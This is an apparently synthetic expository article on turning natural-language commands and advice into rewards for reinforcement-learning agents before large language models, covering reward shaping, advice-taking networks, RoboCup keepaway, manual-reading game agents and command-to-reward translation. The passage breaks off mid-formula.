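# Turning language into rewards: reinforcement learning before large language models

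## What does it mean to turn a sentence into a reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program that plays a video game, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour actions that lead to higher rewards. A programmer usually writes the rule that produces these numbers. From the 1990s to about 2022, researchers looked for ways to replace part of this programming with ordinary sentences. A person would describe a task or offer a hint, and software would convert the words into something a learning algorithm could use. Most of these systems did not use large language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text that can now take on a new task from a written prompt. They relied instead on hand-written rules, or on a small dataset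 collected for the purpose, to connect words with the world.

### The task without the words

Suppose the owner of a household robot says "take the chair to the blue room". Researchers usually state such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The states describe everything that matters at a given moment, here the robot's position and direction, the chair's position, and whether the robot is holding the chair. The actions are what the robot can do, such as step forward, turn left, turn right, grasp or release. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action (a grasp might fail one time in ten). The reward function gives the agent a number for each step and so defines success. Here the reward is 1 on the step that brings the chair into the blue room, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step. The discount factor γ, between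 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the twentieth step is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, at the start.

A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy π is the discounted reward that the robot can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Standing beside the chair gives no reward, but it has a higher value than standing in the garden because the robot is closer to success. The action value Q(s, a) is the value of state s when the robot takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q in every state, and much of reinforcement learning consists of estimating Q from experience.

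The reward in this example is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere, which makes it easy to write but hard to learn from. If the shortest solution takes 20 actions, a robot that picks among its four actions at random will produce that sequence about once in a trillion attempts. Longer routes also work, so the real odds of success are better, but until the robot succeeds once, it has no evidence that any action is better than any other.

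### Where a sentence can enter

None of the five parts contains words, so the designer has to decide where the sentence goes. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) separate tasks that cannot be stated without language from tasks in which language only helps. The owner's command is language of the first kind, because without it the robot cannot know which room to go to. A remark that the hall door sticks would help the robot, but the task can be stated without it.

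The oldest approach is to treat the sentence as advice about action values. "When you are holding the chair, stay out of the kitchen" means that some actions in some states have a low Q-value, and a designer can build this into the agent's estimates before or during learning. In *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, Maclin and Shavlik took advice written in a simple programming language and inserted it into the agent's utility function. The agent then refined the advice through further experience, so it could correct bad advice.

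A sentence can also supply the goal, in which case its words determine the reward function and a different command produces a different task in the same house. In other cases, the environment already gives a sparse reward, and the sentence adds smaller rewards along the way. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) applied this approach to an Atari game, with instructions such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left".

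Language can instead change what the agent tries without changing what counts as success. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl used machine translation techniques to steer an agent's choices in the arcade game Frogger. A description can also split a long task into subgoals, such as finding the chair, picking it up and finding the blue room. These approaches overlap in practice because designers often attach rewards to subgoals.

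### Grounding

All of this assumes that the system can connect the words with the house. Grounding is the linking of words to the objects, states or actions in an environment that they refer to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *Approaching the Symbol Grounding Problem with Probabilistic Graphical Models*, an overview by Tellex, Kollar and colleagues of their work on commands for robots, lists objects, places, paths and events among the things a phrase can refer to. In the owner's command, "the chair" refers to an object and "the blue room" to a place, while "take … to" describes an event that ends with the chair in the room. Once those links exist, the reward function is almost trivial to write, because it only has to check whether the chair's position lies within the blue room.

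Finding the links is the hard part. Tellex and colleagues use grammar to split a command into phrases, and their model estimates the probability that a candidate object, place or action matches each phrase. For "Put the pallet on the truck", the model multiplies four estimates, one each for "put", "the pallet", "on" and "the truck". The estimate for "on" uses features such as whether one object physically supports the other, with weights learned from examples. It does not depend on the word "truck", so the model can apply the same meaning of "on" to new sentences.

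An earlier model by the same group depended heavily on its training data. It followed 67% of 150 written directions through an office environment, while people followed 85%. Many of the people who wrote the directions spelled "through" as "thru", but the model had learned its spatial words from a separate, tidier collection that never used that spelling, so the researchers had to add the synonym by hand.

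### A reward or a policy?

A grounded sentence ℓ can be an input to either a policy or a reward function, and in both cases one model can handle many commands. A language-conditioned policy, π(a | s, ℓ), takes the state and the sentence and returns an action. A language-conditioned reward, R(s, a, ℓ), takes a state, an action and the sentence and returns a number, which a separate learner or planner then uses to choose actions.

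*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between a reward and a policy with the command "go to the fruit bowl". A workable reward is little more than a fruit-bowl detector attached to the robot's camera, and the same detector works in any house. A policy has to produce a different route in each house, so it must solve the language and navigation problems together, and it fails if it gets either one wrong. *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2015) had similarly argued against translating commands into fixed sequences of robot actions. Such a sequence suits one situation, whereas a reward can carry over to a new environment or even to a robot with different actions.

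The drawback of a reward is that the robot still has to plan or practise in the new house before it can carry a chair anywhere. Fu and colleagues accept that a policy may be preferable where there is no time for practice or where practice would be unsafe. Some commands, such as "Go three steps south", specify actions rather than a goal, and a reward that only checks where the chair ends up cannot represent them directly. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* therefore describes a hybrid system that handles both goal commands and step-by-step ones.

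A language-conditioned reward can come from hand-written rules, from labelled examples of success, or from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. Given recordings of people carrying chairs into blue rooms, an IRL method searches for a reward function that scores those recordings highly.

### Adding rewards without changing the task

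A command that specifies only the goal leaves the reward as sparse as before. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning, but it can go badly wrong.

Take a corridor with three cells in a row: A, B and the goal. Reaching the goal pays 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The designer wants to encourage progress and adds a bonus of 0.5 for each arrival at B. Now consider a robot that has just arrived at B, and count its rewards from that arrival. If it goes on to the goal it collects

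0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4

If it walks back to A, returns to B and carries on in this way for ever, it collects the bonus on every second step:

0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.81² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

The best policy under the new reward never reaches the goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a real case from 1998. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider with a reward for driving towards its goal and no penalty for driving away. The rider learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

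Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which additions are safe. Give every state s a score φ(s), its potential, and let the added reward for a move from s to s′ be the discounted change in that score:

F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over two steps the additions come to [γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)]. The two terms in φ(s₁) cancel and leave γ²φ(s₂) − φ(s₀). Every further step cancels in the same way, so for an episode of T steps the sum telescopes:

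F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹Fₜ₋₁ (with t = T) = γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

The term γᵀφ(s_T) is zero if the final potential is zero, and it shrinks to zero if the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded. In either case, only −φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the robot started and not on what it did. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

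The same result follows from the equation that defines the best action values, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Subtract φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γφ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q(s, a) − φ(s) = E[R + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q(s, a) − φ(s) in place of the action value. Since φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, shaping does not change which action has the highest value.

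In the corridor, let the potential be 0.5 at B and 0 elsewhere. The move from A to B now earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the move back earns 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Discounted to the start of the loop, these rewards add up to 0.45 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0. The robot is still rewarded for moving to B, but it loses that reward if it turns back. Before shaping, going on to the goal from B was worth 1, and turning back, then returning and finishing, was worth 0.81. After shaping, they are worth 0.5 and 0.31, so the difference is still 0.19.

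Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows something more about the MDP, adding any reward that is not the discounted change in a potential may make a worse policy have the highest return. The only exception is multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, which is harmless.

The potential must be zero in every terminal state, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose that a stairwell opens off A, that entering it ends the episode and gives no reward, and that the designer has given it a potential of 2. Stepping into it earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and no later step subtracts this amount. Walking from A to the goal is worth only 0.9. Müller and Kudenko (2025) state the rule in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and credit it to Marek Grześ's "Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning" (2017). They also apply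 it to the state in which a training run reaches its step limit, so that a robot standing at B when time runs out does not keep the credit for being there.

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy, but not that an agent will find it quickly. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial Q-values already include the potential. Such shaping therefore acts as advice about action values, and it may not help an agent that starts from the wrong estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested the ideal potential, the true value of each state under the best policy, on a 25 by 25 grid. With all initial Q-values at zero, the agent learned quickly, though its performance took longer to settle. With initial values of 1 or −1, it had not converged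 after 100,000 steps.

Small steps forward can even reduce the agent's reward. With γ = 0.9, a move that raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.55 adds 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.5 = −0.005. Someone also has to choose the potential, which takes careful design and knowledge of the task, as Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) point out. Getting a potential from words is attractive because a person who can say "go through the hall, then left" has some of that knowledge. Goyal and colleagues did this with a network that scored how well the agent's actions matched an instruction.

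### From advice programs to learned rewards

Maclin and Shavlik published their first advice-taking learner in 1994 and a fuller account, *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, in 1996. The theory of potential-based shaping followed in 1999. In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004), Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues set out to replace the programming language with English. They planned to translate the English into formal advice for simulated soccer players.

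During the 2010s, robotics researchers shifted from using language as advice to using it to specify goals. Tellex and colleagues published their grounding models in 2011, and in *Translating English to Reward Functions* (2014), MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues defined the task behind a command as the reward function of an MDP. Researchers then used neural networks for much of the grounding, and by 2019 these networks produced both shaping rewards for Atari games and goal rewards from images of simulated houses. Luketina and colleagues found in 2019 that most studies used artificial sentences, generated from a simple grammar with a small vocabulary, and they urged the field to use models pretrained on large collections of text. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers worked more on using language to guide exploration and subgoals, and some began using pretrained models.

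## How did early learning agents take advice in words?

The first advice-taking agents did not accept English. Maclin and Shavlik's agent took advice in a programming language with English keywords such as IF, THEN and REPEAT. A person watching the agent learn could type in a suggestion at any time, and software then built it into the neural network that estimated the agent's action values.

### Rules inside a network

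A network of this sort takes a description of the current state and returns one value for each action. Hidden units sit between the inputs and the outputs. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Training normally starts from random weights, so the hidden units have no meaning at first. An earlier system from Shavlik's group, described in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, gives units a meaning from the start by turning rules written in logic into a network, which it then refines on examples. Maclin and Shavlik extended this method to an agent that is already learning, by adding hidden units for each new piece of advice.

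*Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (Nandivada, 2000), a set of lecture slides on the 1994 version of the work, reproduces one of the rules. In plain English, it says that if an enemy is near and to the west, and an obstacle is near and to the north, the agent should move east and then north. The agent played a simple video game in which it could move or push in four directions or do nothing. Its sensors divided the surroundings into sectors and measured the percentage of each sector that each type of object filled, so a compiler first had to express "near" and "west" in terms of those percentages.

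Once the two conditions are signals of 0 or 1, a single hidden unit can combine them. Suppose each condition has a weight of 4 and the unit subtracts 6 from the total. If both conditions are true, the total is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, which the standard curve turns into 0.88. If only one is true, the total is −2 and the output is 0.12. The unit is nearly on when the whole IF part holds and nearly off otherwise. A positive link from the unit to the output for "move east" raises the value of that action when both conditions are true. The second move needs memory, so the network also receives the agent's previous action and a record of whether the plan had begun. A second hidden unit uses these inputs to raise the value of "move north" one step later. The language also allowed loops, such as pushing and moving east repeatedly for as long as the agent was surrounded and could still push.

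Later training can change these weights. If moving east works out badly in such situations, training weakens the link to "move east". If the obstacle doesn't matter, training can adjust the weights on the conditions until the unit responds only to the enemy, giving the agent a better rule than the one it received.

In the main experiment, agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four pieces of advice and trained for another 2,000. A comparison group trained for 3,000 episodes without advice. Nandivada gives these averages:

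| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four gains in total reward, which ranged from 30% to 52%, were statistically significant. The other columns are more informative because they suggest that the agents used the content of the advice and did not simply gain from a larger network. Advice about eliminating enemies nearly tripled the number of enemies captured. Advice about being surrounded produced the longest survival, but the smallest total reward of the four advised groups.

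Agents converged to about the same reward whether they received the advice at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000. Nandivada considered it a weakness that the 1994 system took only one piece of advice at a time. In their 1996 account, Maclin and Shavlik found that giving more advice later could raise the reward again, and that their method was more powerful than a naive way of using the same advice.

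All of this depended on a vocabulary that somebody had prepared by hand. A programmer had to ground a term like "OKtoPushEast" by defining it before anyone could use it in advice, and the person giving the advice had to know that the term existed.

### From English to a coaching language

Kuhlmann and colleagues tried to accept advice in English in RoboCup, a competition that includes simulated soccer, where coaching programs instruct teams in a language called CLang. A CLang rule pairs a condition with an action that a player should or should not take. To train a translator, the researchers wrote English versions of 500 CLang statements that teams had produced for the 2003 coaching competition.

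The simplest of their translators rewrites a sentence piece by piece until only CLang remains. For "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", it works as follows:

1. The words "player 2 has the ball" match the pattern "player N has the ball" and become a condition, `(bowner our {2})`, meaning that our player 2 is the ball's owner.
2. The words "pass to player 10" become an action, `(pass {10})`.
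3. "Player 2 should", followed by an action, becomes a directive, `(do our {2} (pass {10}))`.
4. "If", a condition, a comma and a directive become a complete rule, `((bowner our {2}) (do our {2} (pass {10})))`.

The intermediate categories (condition, action, directive) come from CLang's own grammar, so one pattern can serve many sentences. The third pattern, for example, works with any action, not only a pass. Writing hundreds of patterns by hand would be slow, so the group built a system called SILT that learns them from the annotated pairs. They trained it on 90% of the pairs, tested it on the remaining 10%, and repeated this until every pair had been used for testing. SILT translated about a third of new sentences completely correctly and got most of the others largely right.

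A mostly correct translation may not be good enough for advice. One sample statement is an instruction for three players to shoot and not to pass to players 2 to 8. A translator that dropped the "not" would produce an instruction to pass to them. The test sentences were also easier to translate than real advice would be, because the researchers wrote each one to match an existing CLang rule. An exact translation therefore always existed, whereas a remark shouted by a spectator might not have one.

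None of these errors affected the learning experiments, because the translator was not connected to the learning agents. The agents received rules already written in CLang, although the paper's title refers to "natural language advice". In their slides, Kuhlmann and colleagues list the mapping from English to CLang under future work.

### Four pieces of advice for soccer players

The learning task was keepaway, a small part of soccer. Three "keepers" try to hold on to the ball in a 20-metre square while two "takers" try to win it. An episode ends when the takers get the ball or it leaves the square, and the keepers receive a fixed reward for every time step until then. Only the keeper with the ball makes a learned decision, either to hold it or to pass to one of the two teammates. It bases this decision on 13 distances and angles among the players and the centre of the square. The learned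 value of each action estimates how much longer the episode will last if the keeper chooses it.

Kuhlmann and colleagues left this learner as it was and placed an "advice unit" beside it. At each decision, the unit compares the CLang rules with the current state of the game. When a rule's condition holds, the unit adds 2.0 to the value of the recommended action, or subtracts 2.0 if the rule is a warning. The agent then works with the sum:

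Q(s, a) = learned value(s, a) + advice(s, a)

The unit can read the full state of the game, so a rule can refer to things outside the learner's 13 measurements. The researchers gave the players 360-degree vision instead of the simulator's usual 90-degree view so that the unit would always judge the conditions correctly.

The researchers wrote four rules after watching the agents train, and describe them as untuned first thoughts. They tested each rule in five training runs and compared these with five runs without advice.

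The first rule was to hold the ball if no opponent was within 8 metres, because untrained keepers seemed to pass too often. This rule helped consistently, as did a rule to pass to a teammate in a different quarter of the square if that quarter contained no opponents. A rule to pass along an open lane also helped, but less. The fourth rule was not to pass between two players in the same strip along the edge, where noise in the simulator often sends the ball out. It gave no consistent benefit, although it may have helped in one of the five runs.

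In the two clearest cases, the advised keepers reached a better level of play but did not learn faster, which surprised the researchers. Because experience can override the advice, one would expect it to give a head start that fades as the other agents catch up. One possible reason for the result is that the advice unit gave the keepers extra information. The quadrant rule depends on the boundary between two quarters, but keepers cannot locate that boundary exactly from the 13 measurements, which stay the same if the whole scene is rotated. This explanation fits the hold rule less well, since the measurements already include the distances to both takers.

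With two or more rules active, the keepers still usually did better than without advice, but worse than with a single rule. Kuhlmann and colleagues suspected that the rules were cancelling each other out. For example, if no opponent is within 8 metres and the lane to a teammate is open, one rule adds 2.0 to holding and another adds 2.0 to passing, so the difference between the two actions is the same as without advice.

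### Advice as a soft constraint

A fixed bonus of 2.0 takes no account of how much evidence the agent has already gathered. In 2005, Shavlik's group began to use a method called knowledge-based kernel regression, in which a rule becomes a constraint on the learned values that the agent may satisfy only in part. Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, explain a version of it. The value of each action is a weighted sum of measurements such as distances and angles, and after every batch of games the algorithm chooses new weights that minimise

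model size + C × misfit to the data + μ × misfit to the advice

Model size is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and penalising it favours simple models. The misfit to the data is the total gap between the predicted values and the values estimated from the games played so far. The misfit to the advice measures how far the model falls short of what the rules require. The constants C and μ set the relative importance of the terms.

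Under one of their rules, if the player is less than 10 metres from a part of the goal and the angle between that part and the goalkeeper is more than 40 degrees, shooting there should be valued above any other action by at least a margin β. Suppose β is 0.1, and in past games shooting from such positions was worth 0.3 and passing 0.4. A model that matches those values falls short of the rule by 0.2, which adds a penalty of 0.2μ. It could satisfy the rule by overstating the value of shooting by 0.2, but this adds a penalty of about 0.2C for every recorded shot from such a position. If we ignore model size, the model will follow the rule while μ is larger than C times the number of those shots. With C fixed, a rule can therefore override a few conflicting games but not hundreds.

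Torrey and colleagues tested the rule in BreakAway, where three attackers try to score against two opponents, one of them a goalkeeper. A random player scored in about 1% of games, and agents without advice needed about 2,000 games to reach their final level of around 50%. Advised agents scored significantly more often until about game 1,750, after which the two groups were no longer distinguishable. The advised keepers of 2004 had not shown this pattern of an early advantage that faded.

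The 2005 experiments used keepaway, with a new version of the hold rule. If the nearest taker is at least 8 metres away, the value of holding should exceed its average by one second for every metre beyond 8, or three seconds for a taker at 11 metres. After 2,500 games, keepers given this rule and another about when to pass held the ball significantly longer than keepers without advice. The group also tried adding Kuhlmann's fixed bonuses to the same learner and found no improvement, so the benefit of the ±2.0 seems to have depended on which learner was used.

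In the same work, the researchers found an easily missed problem with rules that mention only some measurements. A rule about the distance to one player leaves every other measurement open, and the original mathematics required the rule to hold for all their possible values, however extreme. Any weight on another measurement would break the rule at some value, so the algorithm had to either ignore everything else it had learned about the action or discard the advice. The researchers solved this by adding the realistic range of every measurement to every rule, which stated limits that a human listener would assume, such as that distances on a soccer field are finite.

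### Reading the manual

In all of these systems, a person wrote advice for a particular agent in a language designed for the purpose. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2011) instead describes an agent that played the strategy game Civilization II with the help of the official manual, which the publisher had written for human players. The manual recommends, for example, building a city on a "grassland square with a river running through it".

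The game is far larger than keepaway. On a map of 1,000 squares, a player controls about 18 units on average, each with about 15 actions, which makes roughly 10²¹ combinations per turn. The researchers made this manageable by treating the choice for each unit as independent of the others. The agent uses Monte-Carlo search: before every real move, it plays simulated games from the current position and picks the action whose simulations ended with the highest average score. The action values guide the choices inside the simulations, and the manual influences play through these values.

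Most of the manual is irrelevant at any given moment, so the agent first selects one sentence. It gives every sentence a score based on features of the sentence, the game state and the action under consideration, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(sentence i) = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σ exp(scoreⱼ)

If there were only three sentences, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent would choose them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

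It then labels each word in the selected sentence as describing an action, describing a state or belonging to the background. It works down the sentence's grammatical tree from the root, so each word's label can depend on the label of the word above it. In the advice about cities, "build" and "city" should be labelled as action words and "river" as a state word.

Finally, the agent computes features that combine the labelled words with the game state and the action it is considering. One feature equals 1 if the action is to build a city, the square has a river, the action words include "build" and "city", and the state words include "river". Otherwise it equals 0. The action value is a weighted sum of many such features.

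Nobody told the agent which sentences were relevant or what any word referred to. All the weights, including those for selecting sentences and labelling words, change in response to the same error, which is the difference between the score at the end of a simulation and the score that the agent had predicted:

change in weights = α × (R − Q) × ∇Q

Here R is the score, Q the prediction, α a small step size and ∇Q the direction in which changes to the weights raise the prediction most. If building beside a river leads to a better score than expected, the features that connect "river" with river squares gain weight. Kuhlmann's translator needed 500 hand-made pairs of English and CLang, whereas this agent learned its word meanings from playing. However, it needed a large number of simulated games and had to relearn its action values for every new position.

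Against the game's built-in computer opponent, the agent won more than 78% of full-length games, 27 percentage points more than a similar agent without the manual. In a longer account, Branavan and colleagues (2012) report that it won over 65%, 34 points more than the agent without the manual. The agent without the manual therefore won about 51% of its games in the first set of results and about 31% in the second.

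These margins alone do not prove that the agent understood the advice. The reading agent's network also had extra layers for choosing sentences and labelling words, and a more flexible network may play better whatever text it receives. Comparing two agents that both read the manual gives stronger evidence. Branavan and colleagues found that play improved further when the agent modelled the structure of sentences as well as their relevance, which would be odd if the words were only noise. This evidence is still indirect, because the labelling also adds weights to the network. The researchers wanted only enough analysis to improve play, not a full interpretation of the text. Associating "river" with river squares can improve play even if the agent has no grasp of why rivers are good for cities. Later, pretrained language models already had much of this word knowledge when they were applied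 to the same kind of manual.

### Advice learned from descriptions of play

People often find it easier to describe what they are doing than to state a general rule. Harrison and colleagues (2017) used such descriptions as advice for Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a board full of moving obstacles. They trained a translation network to take a sentence about a move and reconstruct both the move and the 3 by 3 patch of the board around the frog. On a new board, the agent searched the training sentences for the one that best fit its surroundings, and the network converted that sentence into a probability for each move.

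The agent multiplies these probabilities by those from its own action values and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Suppose that, early in training, its own values give two moves a probability of 0.5 each, and the advice gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The combined probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.2, the same as the advice. The researchers gradually weaken the advice until it gives each move 0.5, at which point the agent's choice depends only on its own experience.

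On three unfamiliar boards, agents with this advice learned faster than agents without any, and at least as fast as agents given only the same recorded moves. The advantage was largest on the most crowded board. On the emptiest board, when the teachers made mistakes, agents with sentences did about as well as agents with only recorded moves. On a board of medium density where moves sometimes misfired, only the agent with sentences settled on a stable policy within 25,000 episodes.

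The comparison with recorded moves is a useful control, though part of the gain may come from the network's ability to generalise to new patches rather than from the sentences. One thousand simulated players produced the moves, and a grammar based on human remarks generated the sentences. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that real speech varies far more.

### What an agent can unlearn

Experience can override advice that is added to the action values, which is a clear advantage over giving the advice as an extra reward. Suppose that a keeper has learned that holding the ball is worth 12 in some situation and passing is worth 13. A mistaken rule then adds 2.0 to holding, which raises its value to 14, so the keeper holds. The episodes that follow are still worth only 12 on average, so the learned part of the value falls from 12 towards 10. When the sum drops below 13, the keeper starts passing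 again, even though the rule is still active.

Suppose the designer had instead put the same mistaken belief into the reward, by adding 2.0 each time the keeper chose to hold. The true value of holding would then be at least 14, because the agent measures value only by reward. More training would entrench the mistake, as with the bonus for reaching cell B in the corridor. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it is equivalent to choosing starting values. Kuhlmann's advice unit is also equivalent to this when the learned part is a table with a separate entry for every state and action, all starting at zero. The sum then behaves exactly like a table whose entries started at 2.0, −2.0 or 0.

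Unlearning bad advice is less certain in practice than this example suggests. When advice wrongly encourages an action, the agent tries it and sees the result. A mistaken warning is harder to correct because it discourages the agent from trying the action and discovering the mistake. If a rule lowers the estimated value of a good pass from 13 to 11 and holding is worth 12, the keeper will hold every time except when it explores at random, which the keepers of 2005 did on 1% of their decisions.

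The learner must also be able to represent the correction. A learner that keeps a table with a separate value for each state can subtract 2.0 in exactly the states where a rule applies. Kuhlmann's learner could not do this for the quadrant rule, because its 13 measurements did not determine the boundaries between the quadrants. If that rule had been wrong, cancelling it in one place would have distorted the values in other places that looked the same to the learner.

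There is little direct evidence on how these agents handled bad advice. Kuhlmann and colleagues cite Maclin's 1995 doctoral thesis as showing that an agent can recover reasonably quickly from poor advice. But all four of their own rules were meant to help, and their slides list unlearning bad advice as a future enhancement. The fading in Harrison's system is a weaker safeguard, because it removes good and bad advice on the same schedule. The soft constraints used by Torrey and colleagues come closest to testing advice against evidence, although the rule they tried was sensible.

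To unlearn bad advice, an agent also needs a reward that doesn't depend on the advice. The keepers earned a reward for each time step they kept possession, and Civilization II has a score, so these agents could find out whether a suggestion was good. When the owner of a household robot asks it to move the chair to the blue room, the request is the only source of the goal, so the robot cannot learn from experience in the house that it has misunderstood.

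## How can a robot command be translated into a reward function?

A robot can act on the owner's request by translating it directly into actions. *Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands* trains a parser to do this from English route instructions paired with short control programs, and a robot can follow the parser's output through a building it has never seen. This approach suits requests that describe a route, but "take the chair to the blue room" specifies only where the chair should end up.

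The 2015 system by MacGlashan and colleagues translates a command into a reward function rather than into actions. A planner, a program that computes a policy from a complete description of an MDP, then works out the actions for the house as it currently is. The translator learns from recordings of people carrying out commands, so nobody has to write a reward function for each command.

### A world made of objects

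The group tested its ideas in Cleanup World, a simulated grid of coloured rooms joined by doorways (Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2012, *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions*). The robot moves objects by pushing them, and a push fails if there is a wall or another object on the far side. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) compares this to the puzzle game Sokoban. To move a chair through a doorway, the robot may first have to walk around it, and a chair pushed into a corner can no longer be moved.

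An object-oriented MDP describes a state as a list of objects, each belonging to a class with certain attributes, whereas an ordinary MDP can treat a state as a single item with no internal structure. *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, 2014) uses four classes. The agent has a position, and a block (the paper's term for any movable object) has a position, colour and shape. A room has a colour and boundaries, and a door has boundaries.

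The designer also writes yes-or-no tests, called propositional functions, on these objects. `blockInRoom(c1, r3)` is true if object c1 is inside room r3, `shapeChair(c1)` is true if c1 is a chair, and `roomIsBlue(r3)` is true if r3 is blue. These tests link the words of a command to the house, and the rest of the system only has to choose among them.

A task starts as a lifted reward function, a template with blanks in place of particular objects:

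R = 1 if blockInRoom(?o, ?r) is true after the action, and 0 otherwise

Here ?o can stand for any movable object and ?r for any room. Suppose the house contains a yellow chair, a green bag and three rooms, coloured red, green and blue. There are 2 × 3 = 6 ways to fill in this template. A second template, for going to a room, can be filled in three ways. The robot therefore has nine possible tasks, and the command has to identify one of them.

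Extra conditions on the blanks specify which object and room the command means. For "take the chair to the blue room", these are shapeChair(?o) and roomIsBlue(?r), and only one chair and one room satisfy them. In another house, a different chair and room would satisfy the same conditions. If the house had two chairs, both would satisfy shapeChair(?o), and the owner would have to say "the yellow chair", which adds isYellow(?o).

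### Choosing the most probable task

To get from English to a template and its conditions, the group borrowed IBM Model 2, a statistical method from around 1990 for translating between French and English. The software first writes each candidate task as a string in a "machine language". The string for the owner's command is

`blockInRoom block room shapeChair block roomIsBlue room`

The model contains two sets of probabilities. A translation probability, t, is the chance that a given machine word produces a given English word, such as "take" from `blockInRoom`. An alignment probability, a, is the chance that the English word in position i comes from the machine word in position j, given the lengths of the two strings. Apart from a constant, the probability of an English command e given a machine string m is

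Pr(e | m) = Πᵢ Σⱼ a(j | i) × t(eᵢ | mⱼ)

For each English word, the formula adds up the ways the machine words could have produced it, then multiplies these sums together.

This example uses made-up probabilities for the owner's command. The words "take", "chair" and "blue" each align with the position of the matching machine word with probability 0.6, and with one of the other positions with probability 0.4. A matching machine word produces its English word with probability 0.4, and any other machine word produces it with probability 0.01. If the string contains `roomIsBlue`, the probability of "blue" is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.244. If it contains `roomIsGreen` instead, the probability is only 0.01. The calculation can omit the other words in the command ("the", "to" and "room") because they are about equally likely under every task.

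| Task | "take" | "chair" | "blue" | Product | Probability of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair to blue room | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.0145 | 0.885 |
| Chair to green room | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.036 |
| Chair to red room | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.036 |
| Bag to blue room | 0.244 | 0.01 | 0.244 | 0.0006 | 0.036 |
| Robot to blue room | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.244 | 0.00002 | 0.003 |

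The other four tasks share the remaining 0.003. The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each product by the probability of the task before anyone spoke and rescales the results to add up to 1. The model treats the two templates as equally likely at first, so each of the three "go" tasks starts at 1/6 and each of the six "take" tasks at 1/12. (The example gives each task only one description. The full model adds up every set of conditions that is true of the objects, such as "yellow" with or without "chair".)

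The planner now receives a reward function that returns 1 when the yellow chair is in the blue room. Actions in Cleanup World always have the same effect, so the planner can use an ordinary search for the shortest solution. If a push could sometimes fail, the planner would have to account for chance, but the translation from command to reward function would stay the same.

### Learning the words from demonstrations

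The translator needs examples of commands paired with their machine strings, but a recording only shows what someone did after hearing the command. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the missing string from those actions. Because the designer has already listed the templates, the algorithm only has to calculate how probable the recorded actions would be under each candidate task, instead of searching through every conceivable reward function.

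The calculation assumes that people usually choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes:

Pr(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

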